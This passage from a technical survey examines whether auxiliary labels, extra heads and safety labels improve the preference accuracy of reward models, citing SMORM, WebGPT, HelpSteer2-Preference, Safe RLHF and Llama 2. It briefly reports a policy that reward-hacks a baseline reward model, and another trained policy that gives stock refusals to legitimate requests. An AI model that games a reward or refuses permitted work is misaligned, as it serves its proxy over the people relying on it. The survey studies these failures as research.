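For example, in a shared network with two parameters, a preference gradient of (1, 0) and an auxiliary gradient of (−2, 1) have a cosine of −0.89. With an auxiliary weight of k = 1, the gradients sum to (−1, 1), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the parameters by (0.1, −0.1). To a first approximation, the auxiliary loss falls by 0.3 and the preference loss rises by 0.1. The preference loss would fall if k were below 0.5.

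PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_pref′ = g_pref − (g_pref · g_aux / |g_aux|²) · g_aux

and the same with the roles swapped. Here the results are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.2, 1.4).

PCGrad treats the two targets as equals, which a reward model's developer may not want. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) changes only the less important gradient, in that case the user's fine-tuning task, and leaves the safety gradient intact. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, simply drop the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine is negative. On the example, the methods compare as follows:

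| Method | Combined gradient | Change in preference loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, k = 1 | (−1, 1) | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Sum, k = 0.25 | (0.5, 0.25) | −0.05 | +0.075 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Project the auxiliary gradient only | (1, 1) | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Drop the auxiliary gradient | (1, 0) | −0.10 | +0.20 |

None of these remedies lowers the preference loss by more than the 0.10 that training on preferences alone would achieve. When the gradients conflict on a step, the remedies can limit the damage, but any gain has to come from other steps or from better features later on. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the losses at each step. Here its gradient equals 3 times the preference gradient plus 1.4 times the auxiliary one, which is a weighted sum with k = 0.47 and a larger step.

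Conflict between the two gradients isn't always harmful. Yu and colleagues expect it to do damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. To stop the network from memorising a rater's mistake, the auxiliary gradient has to oppose the preference gradient on the mislabelled pair, so a method that removes all conflict would also remove this protection.

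### Do the gradient remedies work?

Du and colleagues prove that their rule still reaches a local minimum of the main loss if the learning rate is small enough, but not that it gets there faster or finds a better one. They tested it on image recognition, where the main task was to recognise one class and the auxiliary task another. For similar classes, such as Siberian huskies and malamutes, the auxiliary task improved accuracy early in training but left final accuracy about the same. For unrelated ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, training on both tasks without the rule did worse than training on the main task alone. The rule eventually recovered the lost accuracy, but it began blocking the auxiliary gradient only after about 15,000 steps. The gradient cosines it relies on are also noisy when computed from small batches.

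A more recent test casts doubt on whether gradient conflict explains the harm from a second target. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks both to answer questions about coloured grids and to draw grids from descriptions. Across 63 runs, conflict early in training had a rank correlation of −0.198 with the final score, with a confidence interval that included zero. Removing all of the conflict by projection changed the score by −0.002, while the spread between random seeds was 0.037. PCGrad scored 0.820, compared with 0.814 for simply adding the gradients. However, the two gradients were already nearly perpendicular, so there was little conflict to remove. A label that directly opposes the preference could behave differently.

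The tests closest to reward modelling train the language model itself. *ORPG* (2026) rewards a policy for both correctness and brevity, and accuracy rose by 1.20 points with a projection that prioritises correctness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adjusts the gradients of several preference losses, without a reward model, and reports better trade-offs in summarisation and safety. Both papers treat every objective as a goal in itself, so they don't show whether projection would improve preference accuracy.

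There is evidence that objectives can interfere inside a reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small models on pairs about helpfulness, pairs about harmlessness, or both. On 17 helpfulness tests, the helpfulness-only models averaged 51.3% and the mixed models 50.3%, even though both had trained on helpfulness pairs. Nearly half of the neurons associated with the two goals were shared. Copying the activity of those neurons from the single-goal models into the mixed model pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. But a one-point difference is small, and these models had one score for both goals, which leaves more room for conflict than a separate head does.

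### What each account predicts

The accounts mostly agree about the amount of preference data but disagree about model size:

| Account | More preference pairs | Larger model | Worse auxiliary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks if pretraining already taught the property | Gain shrinks |
| Slowly learned features | Gain shrinks if the new pairs include cases where the easy feature fails | Gain shrinks if pretraining already built the feature | Gain vanishes if the label follows the easy feature |
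| Less fitting of noise | Gain shrinks | Gain grows if the larger model overfits more | Some random noise is tolerable |
| Biased label | At a fixed k, gain turns into harm | No clear change | Harm grows with the bias, and more labels don't cure it |
| Limited capacity | Harm persists | Harm shrinks | Harm grows as the label becomes less related |

The chemistry experiments by Gardner and colleagues fit the predictions about data and label quality. Pretraining on 10,000 approximate labels, which take less compute to produce, cut the error by 85% when the network had 1,000 accurate labels, but by 50% when it had 100,000. Of two approximate methods that each supplied energies and forces, the one with energies closer to the accurate ones helped more (an average difference of 18.3 millielectronvolts per atom, compared with 47.3). In larger networks, improvements on the approximate labels led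 to larger improvements on the accurate ones. A one-million-parameter network with two heads stopped improving as the data grew, which Gardner and colleagues attributed to a lack of capacity. Their accurate labels contained no human disagreement, though, so preference data have more noise for a second target to counteract.

How to interpret a negative result depends on how the auxiliary weight k was chosen. A search that includes k = 0 can always select the baseline, so a large drop in preference accuracy after careful tuning would be surprising under any of these accounts. A drop at a single weight chosen without tuning may only mean that the weight was too high for the amount of preference data.

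## Have separate heads for extra labels improved preference accuracy?

Few developers have published the preference accuracy of a reward model trained with and without a separate head for extra labels. DeepMind published no such comparison for GopherCite. Meta's paper on its language model Llama 2, *Llama 2* (2023), includes an ablation, but Meta applied the extra label to the reward score itself rather than to a separate head. The results of the remaining experiments range from a null result at OpenAI to gains of up to nine points on a benchmark, and some of these experiments isolate the effect of the extra head much better than others.

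### What a fair test needs

A fair test trains models with and without the extra heads on the same preference pairs, tunes them equally and repeats the runs with several random seeds. It also needs a second baseline that uses the extra labels without a separate head. Otherwise, a gain might come from the extra information rather than from the heads.

One way to build this baseline is to turn the extra labels into preference pairs. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this so that a single architecture could learn from both kinds of data. They appended the correct label and the incorrect label to copies of the same text, and trained the model to score the correctly labelled copy higher. For a supported answer the pair would be

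answer + "supported" > answer + "unsupported"

The loss on this pair is −log σ(r(answer + "supported") − r(answer + "unsupported")), which is binary cross-entropy with the difference between the two scores as the logit. This baseline therefore learns from the same labels as the two-head model, with the same kind of loss, but through the reward head. If it improves as much as the two-head model, the gain comes from the labels and the second head is unnecessary.

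A simpler method pairs a supported answer with an unsupported answer to the same prompt and marks the supported one as preferred. It can't use the labels when both answers are supported or both are unsupported. It also trains the model to always prefer the supported answer, though raters may sometimes prefer the other one.

The way labels are recast can matter a lot. Askell and colleagues also pre-trained models on millions of comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on smaller datasets. In one version, they replaced each ranked pair A > B with two pairs, one teaching the model to label A "good" and the other to label B "bad". The new pairs added no information, but they raised accuracy by about 5 points on average when the later training used 500 pairs, and by 2 points when it used 5,000. They suggest that a model pre-trained on one ranking has to unlearn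 it when the next dataset ranks things differently. A developer who tries only one way of recasting the labels could therefore underestimate the baseline.

The test set also has to be large enough. On 1,000 pairs, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If two models made independent errors, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2 points, so a two-point gain could easily be chance.

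Both models are tested on the same pairs, and they usually get most of the same ones right. A paired test counts only the pairs that exactly one model gets right. Suppose there are 100 of these in a test set of 1,000, and the model with the extra head gets 60 right while the baseline gets 40. The gain is 20 pairs, or 2 points. If the models were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √100 = 10, so the gain is two standard errors. At this rate of disagreement, detecting a one-point gain at two standard errors takes about 4,000 test pairs, compared with about 17,000 without pairing.

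Using more test pairs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation reward models had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.1 points. Training five of each model and comparing their averages reduces the standard error to 0.5.

### Predicting what raters noticed

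OpenAI had unusually detailed labels for this experiment. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to search the web and answer questions with quoted references. Contractors then compared pairs of answers, spending about ten minutes on each pair. They rated how trustworthy the references were and marked each claim for its relevance and how well it was supported. They also compared the two answers on coherence, unsupported and irrelevant information, and the usefulness of the information at each level of support. They gave their overall verdict last.

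The final reward model learned only from the verdicts. Nakano and colleagues tried predicting some of the other annotations as an auxiliary loss, but this didn't significantly improve validation accuracy. They published no numbers and didn't specify which annotations they used, how they added these predictions to the model or what loss weight they chose. The result rules out a large, easy gain in their setting, but a small one remains possible.

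The data would have been enough to detect a moderate gain. OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on about 16,000 and kept 5,500 for evaluation. If two models ranked a tenth of those 5,500 differently, a paired test of their accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

Noisy verdicts probably don't explain the null result by themselves. Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. By the same calculation as for the InstructGPT labelers, a perfect model would match a single contractor's verdict about 84% of the time, so the model's accuracy isn't capped at 73%.

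A more likely problem is that many of the annotations were missing. For most of the project, OpenAI required the full set in only a tenth of comparisons and just the final verdict in the rest. The annotations also overlapped with the verdict, since the instructions put unsupported information first among the criteria for choosing an answer. And the reward model started from a GPT-3 model already trained to answer questions with references, so it may have had the relevant features before training on any comparisons. Nakano and colleagues still considered the auxiliary loss a promising direction.

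### Adding ratings of several attributes

The largest published gains come from SMORM, a method that Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. It puts two linear heads on one network. The reward head learns from preference pairs in the usual way, while the other head predicts numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The total loss is an unweighted sum:

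L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + Σⱼ (predicted ratingⱼ − actual ratingⱼ)²

The two terms are averages over separate datasets, so the rated answers don't have to come from the preference pairs. The formula sums the squared errors of all the attributes, so a head that is off by one point on each of five attributes has a loss of 5. That is about seven times the preference loss of an untrained model, so a weight of 1 doesn't balance the two terms.

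At test time, developers can use the reward head, the attribute head or an average of the two. The SMORM-F version uses only the reward head, so its attribute head is purely auxiliary.

Zhang and colleagues trained SMORM on two mixtures of data. The larger had 400,000 preference pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback and 240,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT models. The smaller had 40,000 of the preference pairs and 20,000 answers from HelpSteer2, which human annotators rated. The base models were Google's gemma-2B-it, with two billion parameters, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with seven billion. Their RewardBench scores were:

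| Base model, preference pairs | Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma, 400,000 | Baseline | 95.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| gemma, 400,000 | SMORM-F | 96.1 | 45.5 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| gemma, 40,000 | Baseline | 94.7 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| gemma, 40,000 | SMORM-F | 96.1 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| Mistral, 400,000 | Baseline | 96.6 | 52.4 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 76.3 |
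| Mistral, 400,000 | SMORM-F | 97.8 | 55.3 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| Mistral, 40,000 | Baseline | 94.9 | 51.7 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral, 40,000 | SMORM-F | 95.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |

Average accuracy rose in all four comparisons, by 3.5 to 9.3 points. The gains were larger with fewer preference pairs, as most of the theoretical accounts predict, but the source of the ratings also changed. Accuracy on hard chat improved every time, although both Gemma models stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

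These gains are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test pairs, since the gemma baseline's average has a standard error of only about 0.8 points. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because Zhang and colleagues give one score per model. They also took the baseline scores from the paper on GRM, a rival method that keeps training the network to generate text, so the two sets of models may not have been tuned equally.

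Category scores in the same tables also change a lot with label smoothing, which treats each preference label as less certain and adds no data. It raised gemma's reasoning score from 65.3 to 77.4 with 400,000 pairs, and Mistral's from 62.4 to 79.7 with 40,000 pairs. Both are higher than SMORM-F's reasoning scores. It also lowered gemma's safety score from 66.2 to 53.8 with 40,000 pairs. A ten-point change in one category therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model learned something useful from new labels.

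RewardBench covers different kinds of prompts from the training data. On held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback itself, adding the HelpSteer2 ratings raised gemma's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.9% with 40,000 training pairs, and from 72.1% to 76.0% with 400,000. The 20,000 rated answers therefore added about 4 points, while another 360,000 preference pairs added only 3.3 points to the baseline. That would make the ratings far more efficient per example than preference pairs, which is a strong reason to repeat the experiment with several seeds.

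### Extra labels or extra data?

In the main comparison, SMORM trained on rated answers as well as preference pairs, while the baseline trained only on the pairs. Some of the gain could come from the extra data, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a baseline trained on the same ratings converted into pairs.

A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. In one version, the ratings came from UltraFeedback and the preference pairs were derived from those ratings. SMORM-F scored 56.4 on RewardBench and the baseline 52.9. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 36.7 to 49.6. Guessing would score about 50, so the auxiliary head raised reasoning accuracy from well below chance to about chance.

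The other version is more convincing. It used about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, with ratings only for those HelpSteer2 answers that also appeared in the pairs. SMORM-F therefore got extra labels but no extra answers. Its average was 69.6, against 65.8 for the baseline, and it did better in every category:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
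| Baseline | 73.4 | 60.5 | 79.8 | 49.6 | 65.8 |
| SMORM-F | 80.4 | 62.1 | 80.7 | 55.1 | 69.6 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that predicting extra labels can improve a reward head. But it comes from a single run of each model, and it doesn't show whether the same ratings would have helped as much if converted to preference pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested rating-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, using 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The reward head beat its baseline at every weight except 10, where it was slightly worse. This pattern is consistent with the ratings being a useful but imperfect auxiliary label.

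The attribute head gained even more than the reward head. Mistral's average attribute score reached 66.0 on RewardBench when it was trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings alone, and 79.9 when it was trained jointly with 40,000 preference pairs. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use this effect deliberately in a reward model for robot videos. The model mainly predicts how much of the task the robot has completed. It also predicts whether the robot has succeeded at each frame and, as an auxiliary target, which of two videos is preferred. The three losses have equal weights. They report that the preference loss helps the model tell successful attempts from poor ones. This supports joint training, but it concerns using preferences to improve other predictions, not adding a binary label to improve preference prediction.

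### Did the gains carry over to policies?

Zhang and colleagues tested SMORM by using it to choose among answers from gemma-2B-it and to provide the reward for training that model. They judged the results with a larger "gold" reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. In the first round of tests, the preference pairs also came from Unified-Feedback.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which is a demanding test, the baseline reward model led to clear reward hacking. The gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the baseline's own score kept rising. With SMORM-F, the gold score rose throughout. In best-of-n with gemma reward models and up to 405 answers per prompt, choosing from more answers lowered the gold score for the baseline and raised it for SMORM-F.

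When built on Mistral and trained on Skywork preference pairs, the baseline reward model showed no obvious hacking. The extra head may therefore help less when the reward model is stronger, although SMORM still had the best gold scores.

GPT-4o also compared the trained policies on 500 prompts. Against the baseline policy, the SMORM-F policy won 75.7% of comparisons and lost 23.8% with the smaller data mixture, and won 71.3% and lost 28.0% with the larger one.

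One control suggests that sharing a network mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. In the Skywork best-of-n test with gemma, this average did worse than the preference model alone, while SMORM-F did better. The attribute ratings seem to have helped more by shaping the features than by providing a second score for each answer.

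In a further analysis, training against the baseline improved only the complexity and verbosity of the policy's answers, while training against SMORM-F improved all five attributes. This result is less informative because the attribute scores came from SMORM's own attribute head rather than an independent source.

### What the theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain these results. One sets a floor under the average attribute score of any answer with a high reward:

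average attribute score ≥ c · r − ε

Here c and ε are constants. The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the ratings and preferences are positively correlated overall. It could explain why SMORM-F works about as well as averaging both heads. But the proof treats the features as given and replaces the preference loss with a squared error. It relates two heads on the same features but doesn't show that joint training improved those features. The constant ε grows with the size of the features, so the lower bound may be too low to be useful.

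The other theorem is about accuracy. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Information from separate labels adds up:

I(joint) = I(preferences) + I(ratings)

More information reduces the variance of the estimated parameters, and so reduces the mean squared error (MSE) in the reward. An accompanying lemma shows that the average error in the predicted preference probability is at most ¼ · √(2 · MSE), so if the MSE is 0.08, the average error is at most 0.10.

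This argument holds in the limit of large datasets and assumes that training finds unbiased estimates, which means that a single set of shared parameters must fit both the true preferences and the true ratings. In the earlier example with one number, this sets the bias b to zero, and a correctly weighted label with no bias can't make the estimate worse. The assumption therefore rules out bias, the main reason to expect harm from joint training. The theorem supports joint training when the ratings measure what raters care about, but it doesn't show that they do.

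### Ratings first, preferences second

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia avoided the problem of unequal data by collecting both kinds of label for the same answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer in each pair and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Removing pairs without a clear preference left 6,766 for training.

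They trained all their reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tried the same three learning rates for each. They trained some models on ratings, some on preferences and some on both in sequence. The "scaled" preference loss in the table multiplies the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference is.

| Training | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
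| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with standard loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then the ratings recast as pairs | 92.9 |
| Preferences with scaled loss, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

Predicting four more attributes didn't help. The model with all five scored 0.6 points below the one with helpfulness alone, even though Wang and colleagues tuned the weights for combining its five outputs on RewardBench itself, choosing from about four million combinations (21 possible values for each weight). The gap is small, since a score near 93 has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training with auxiliary heads, because the other four outputs contributed to the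 final score.

Training on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences beat training on preferences alone by 1.2 points with the standard loss, 1.0 with the scaled loss, and 1.5 with a third loss that requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences. The gain is more convincing because it appeared with all three losses. The comparison with training on helpfulness ratings alone is less impressive, since only the scaled loss improved on that method's score of 93.0.

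Unlike joint training, this procedure uses only the preference loss in its second stage, so there is no loss weight to choose and the two gradients never conflict in the same step. Nothing in that stage makes the network keep what it learned from the ratings. There is also no separate auxiliary head, because the output that first predicts helpfulness becomes the reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that this gives preference training a better starting point than a new head, which begins with a high loss. Some of the gain might therefore come from a better-initialised head rather than better features.

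The order of training also matters. Training on preferences first and helpfulness second gave 92.2, which is worse than training on helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the scores. Their preference-trained models produced rewards from about −35 to 5, while the helpfulness ratings ran from 0 to 4, so the second stage began with very large errors.

They also ran a version of the recasting control. After training on helpfulness ratings, they continued with preference pairs derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings instead of the annotators' actual choices. This gave 92.9, no better than the starting model, while the actual choices gave 93.7. The preferences therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This control doesn't test whether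 recast ratings would help a model that has learned only from preferences, which is the comparison needed to evaluate an auxiliary head.

None of these differences is large compared with the other sources of variation. Wang and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score, which makes all the scores a little too high. They later removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, less than half a percent of the total, and retrained the best model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a drop almost as large as some of the gaps in the table.

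### Labels for the reasons behind a choice

The closest recent match to a preference model with a binary auxiliary head comes from robotics. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people saw pairs of paths that a simulated robot took around obstacles, chose the better path, and ticked their reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

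The reward model is a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units. One head gives each step of a path a reward, and the discounted sum of these rewards is the path's score. A second head averages the hidden features over the whole path and predicts a yes or no for each reason. The total loss is

L = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg

The last term penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. It needs no labels, so it is a useful comparison for the reason tags.

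The model predicts the tags only for the preferred path and only from that path's features, which is a weakness because some of the reasons are comparisons. For example, "shorter" means shorter than the rejected path, and the reason head has no information about that path.

Nayak and colleagues trained four reward models, with and without each of the two extra terms, and used each one to train navigation policies. They added the learned reward to the ordinary task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators also compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them. The table gives success rates and annotators' preference rates, in percent:

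| Loss | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| With reason tags | 73.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| With the penalty | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| With both | 78.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |

Adding reason tags to the preference loss improved every measure. The annotators' preference rate nearly doubled at the lower weight and nearly tripled at the higher one. But the penalty did better than the tags on all four measures without using any labels. Adding tags to the penalty raised success by 3.3 points at one weight but lowered it by 8.4 at the other, and it slightly lowered the annotators' preference rate at both. The tags' one consistent benefit was keeping the robot farther from obstacles. Even with the penalty, they increased average clearance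 from 1.80 to 1.99 at the lower weight and from 2.05 to 2.18 at the higher one.

One explanation is that the preference-only reward was erratic and almost any constraint would have steadied it. The tags would then have helped mostly by limiting how closely the network could fit the preferences, rather than by teaching it why people chose a path. The experiment is too small to settle this. Nayak and colleagues describe 30 test runs per method, so a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 8 points.

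The paper gives no final figures for preference accuracy, and they would have been too imprecise to mean much, because only 35 of the dataset's 350 comparisons were reserved for validation. With 35 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

### Null results and indirect comparisons

*MENLO* (2025) rates how natural a model's answers would seem to native speakers of 47 languages. A four-billion-parameter judge trained on all the rating dimensions performed about as well as judges trained on one dimension each, except on local factual accuracy. This judge was trained with reinforcement learning and has no separate heads, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether they help.

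A second *MENLO* experiment did find a gain. The simplest version rewarded the judge only for giving exactly the right rating. Adding partial credit for near misses and a bonus for ranking the two answers correctly raised preference accuracy by 1.7 points. Much of that gain may come from the ranking bonus, which trains the judge directly on the preference.

*TASTE* (2026) collects people's preferences between AI-generated graphic designs. Its preference model has a small network for each ranking criterion and a binary head for hallucinations, all on top of a frozen encoder for images and text. Training the hallucination head changes neither the encoder nor the ranking networks, so it can't improve preference accuracy. The model's accuracy also stayed at 58.3%, plus or minus 1.1 points, across the usual regularisation settings, which is too low and too variable to reveal a small gain.

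*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares reward models for systems that handle both images and text, but it evaluates them by the policies they produce. One design has parallel heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another trains those two heads, freezes them and then trains a third to combine their scores. The parallel design produced the best policy, while the staged design's policy was only slightly better than the starting model. A reward model with a single head did far worse, producing a policy that gave stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. These results support keeping conflicting labels in separate heads, but they don't show that the parallel model predicted preferences more accurately.

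## What happens when the binary label acts on the reward score itself?

Without a second head, a single score must rank the answers to a prompt in the order people prefer, and also be positive for answers with one label and negative for answers with the other. In the published ablations, adding the label loss changed ranking performance by amounts ranging from under one point for Meta's Llama 2 to about four points for a reward model built for mathematics and coding. It had a much larger effect on whether the score's sign matched the label.

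### A label as a comparison with a borderline answer

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) derives this design most clearly. Annotators first judged whether each answer was safe, meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a separate network, the cost model. Its score C works like a reward with the sign reversed, so a higher cost means a more harmful answer. For a pair in which annotators judged answer H more harmful than answer L, the loss is

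−log σ(C(H) − C(L)) − log σ(s_H · C(H)) − log σ(s_L · C(L))

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the usual preference loss. The other two are binary cross-entropy on single answers, but Dai and colleagues show that they also follow from the Bradley-Terry model. Imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and fix its cost at 0. The probability that an unsafe answer y is more harmful than the borderline answer is

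σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y))

For a safe answer y, the probability that the borderline answer is the more harmful one is

σ(0 − C(y)) = σ(−C(y))

The negative logarithms of these probabilities are the two label terms. Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because the formula uses only its cost score. A labelled pair therefore counts as three comparisons, one between its two answers and one between each answer and the borderline answer.

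The label terms fix the zero point of the score, which the preference loss does not set. Because a borderline answer gets the same score for every prompt, the labels also discourage the model from shifting all the scores for one prompt up or down relative to those for another.

### When rankings and labels fit on one scale

The two conditions are compatible only if annotators never rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same group at Peking University, made this a rule of its harmlessness ranking. For Llama 2, Meta similarly left out every pair in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

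Helpfulness rankings often break this rule. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, an answer that follows the instruction is more helpful by Dai and colleagues' definition than a refusal, but less safe. If the safety label acted on the helpfulness score, the two losses would push that pair in opposite directions. Keeping helpfulness in a separate model avoids the problem, but then the label cannot improve helpfulness predictions.

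Labels and comparisons can rank two answers in the same order but imply different gaps between their scores. Suppose 80% of annotators call answer A safe, 50% call answer B safe, and 95% judge A the safer of the two. If a higher reward means a safer answer, the labels alone would put A at 1.39 and B at 0, a gap that predicts only 80% of annotators would choose A. Training with one comparison and one label for each answer gives scores of 1.83 and −0.25. Those scores predict that 86% of annotators would call A safe, 44% would call B safe, and 89% would judge A safer, each about 6 percentage points off.

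The order is still right, so preference accuracy doesn't drop in this example. A developer who also needs accurate probabilities could apply the label loss to a·r + b instead of r, and learn a and b during training. The boundary between the labels would then be at r = −b/a instead of r = 0.

### How accurate are the cost models?

The BeaverTails cost model put 95.62% of held-out answers on the correct side of zero, but ranked only 74.37% of held-out pairs correctly. Ji and colleagues trained it on about 27,000 comparisons and tested it on about 3,000, so the ranking accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Always guessing "unsafe" would have classified about 57% of the answers correctly.

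The gap between the two accuracies isn't surprising, because correct signs guarantee a correct ranking only when one answer is safe and the other isn't. If the labels of the two answers were independent, about 49% of pairs would be mixed in this way. If the model ranked 95% of those correctly, its accuracy on the remaining pairs would be only about 55%. Answers to the same prompt probably tend to share a label, so the true share of mixed pairs is lower and the accuracy on the rest somewhat higher.

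Dai and colleagues trained new cost models as their policy improved. Between the first and second rounds, sign accuracy fell by 11 points while preference accuracy rose slightly. The answers in later rounds came from safer policies, and researchers had added prompts designed to provoke failures, so safe and unsafe answers were probably harder to tell apart.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to prompts that contain images. Their loss multiplies both label terms by an adjustable weight k, but they give no value for k and don't compare different settings. They did vary the amount of data:

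| Cost model | Preference accuracy | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 74.4% | 95.6% |
| Safe RLHF, second round | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Safe RLHF, third round | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Safe RLHF, all rounds combined | 70.4% | 85.8% |
| Safe RLHF-V, 5,000 pairs | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| Safe RLHF-V, 10,000 pairs | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Safe RLHF-V, 30,000 pairs | 80.4% | 89.7% |

With 5,000 pairs, the image cost model barely ranked better than chance, despite having two labels for every pair. A helpfulness reward model trained on the same number of pairs, without labels, reached 82.2%. Harmlessness may be harder to rank, so this doesn't show that the labels reduced accuracy. But most theoretical accounts predict that extra labels help most when preference data are scarce, and here they weren't enough to make the ranking accurate.

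None of these experiments trained the same cost model without the labels, so the accuracies can't show what the labels contributed.

### What the zero point is for

Dai and colleagues needed the zero point because they trained the policy to maximise its average helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold. Without a meaningful zero, the developer would have no principled place to set that threshold. To enforce the constraint, training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the average cost is above the threshold and lowering it once the average cost is below.

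Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in the first round and lowered it to −3 in the next two. The constraint applies only to the average cost, so an answer with a cost of −10 can offset one at +4. A stricter threshold leaves less room for this. Over the three rounds, the share of answers that annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. New prompts and new annotations in each round also contributed to the drop.

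They also replaced the adaptive λ with seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive λ.

Two experiments removed the rankings and kept the labels. For *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. When GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the starting model, Alpaca-7B, the policy trained with the full cost model won 82.6% of the time on harmlessness, while those trained with the classifiers won 64.5% (using the highest of the 14 probabilities) or 59.1% (using their mean). Dai and colleagues replaced the cost with the raw output of a single safety classifier and also saw much less improvement in harmlessness.

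The comparison with the single classifier is more informative, because the 14 separate classifiers differ from the cost model in more ways than lacking rankings. Both results suggest that rankings add useful information to labels, but neither shows whether labels improve a model that already learns from rankings.

### Llama 2: a small ranking gain and a large threshold gain

Meta tested that question directly. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and added a label loss to the safety model's score. In the safety data, both answers were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. Here a high score means safe, and a negative score flags an answer as unsafe. The ablation gave these results, in percent:

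| Measure | Preference loss only | With label loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, only the preferred answer safe | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy, both answers safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Accuracy, both answers unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Average accuracy | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Recall of unsafe answers | 73.0 | 90.4 |

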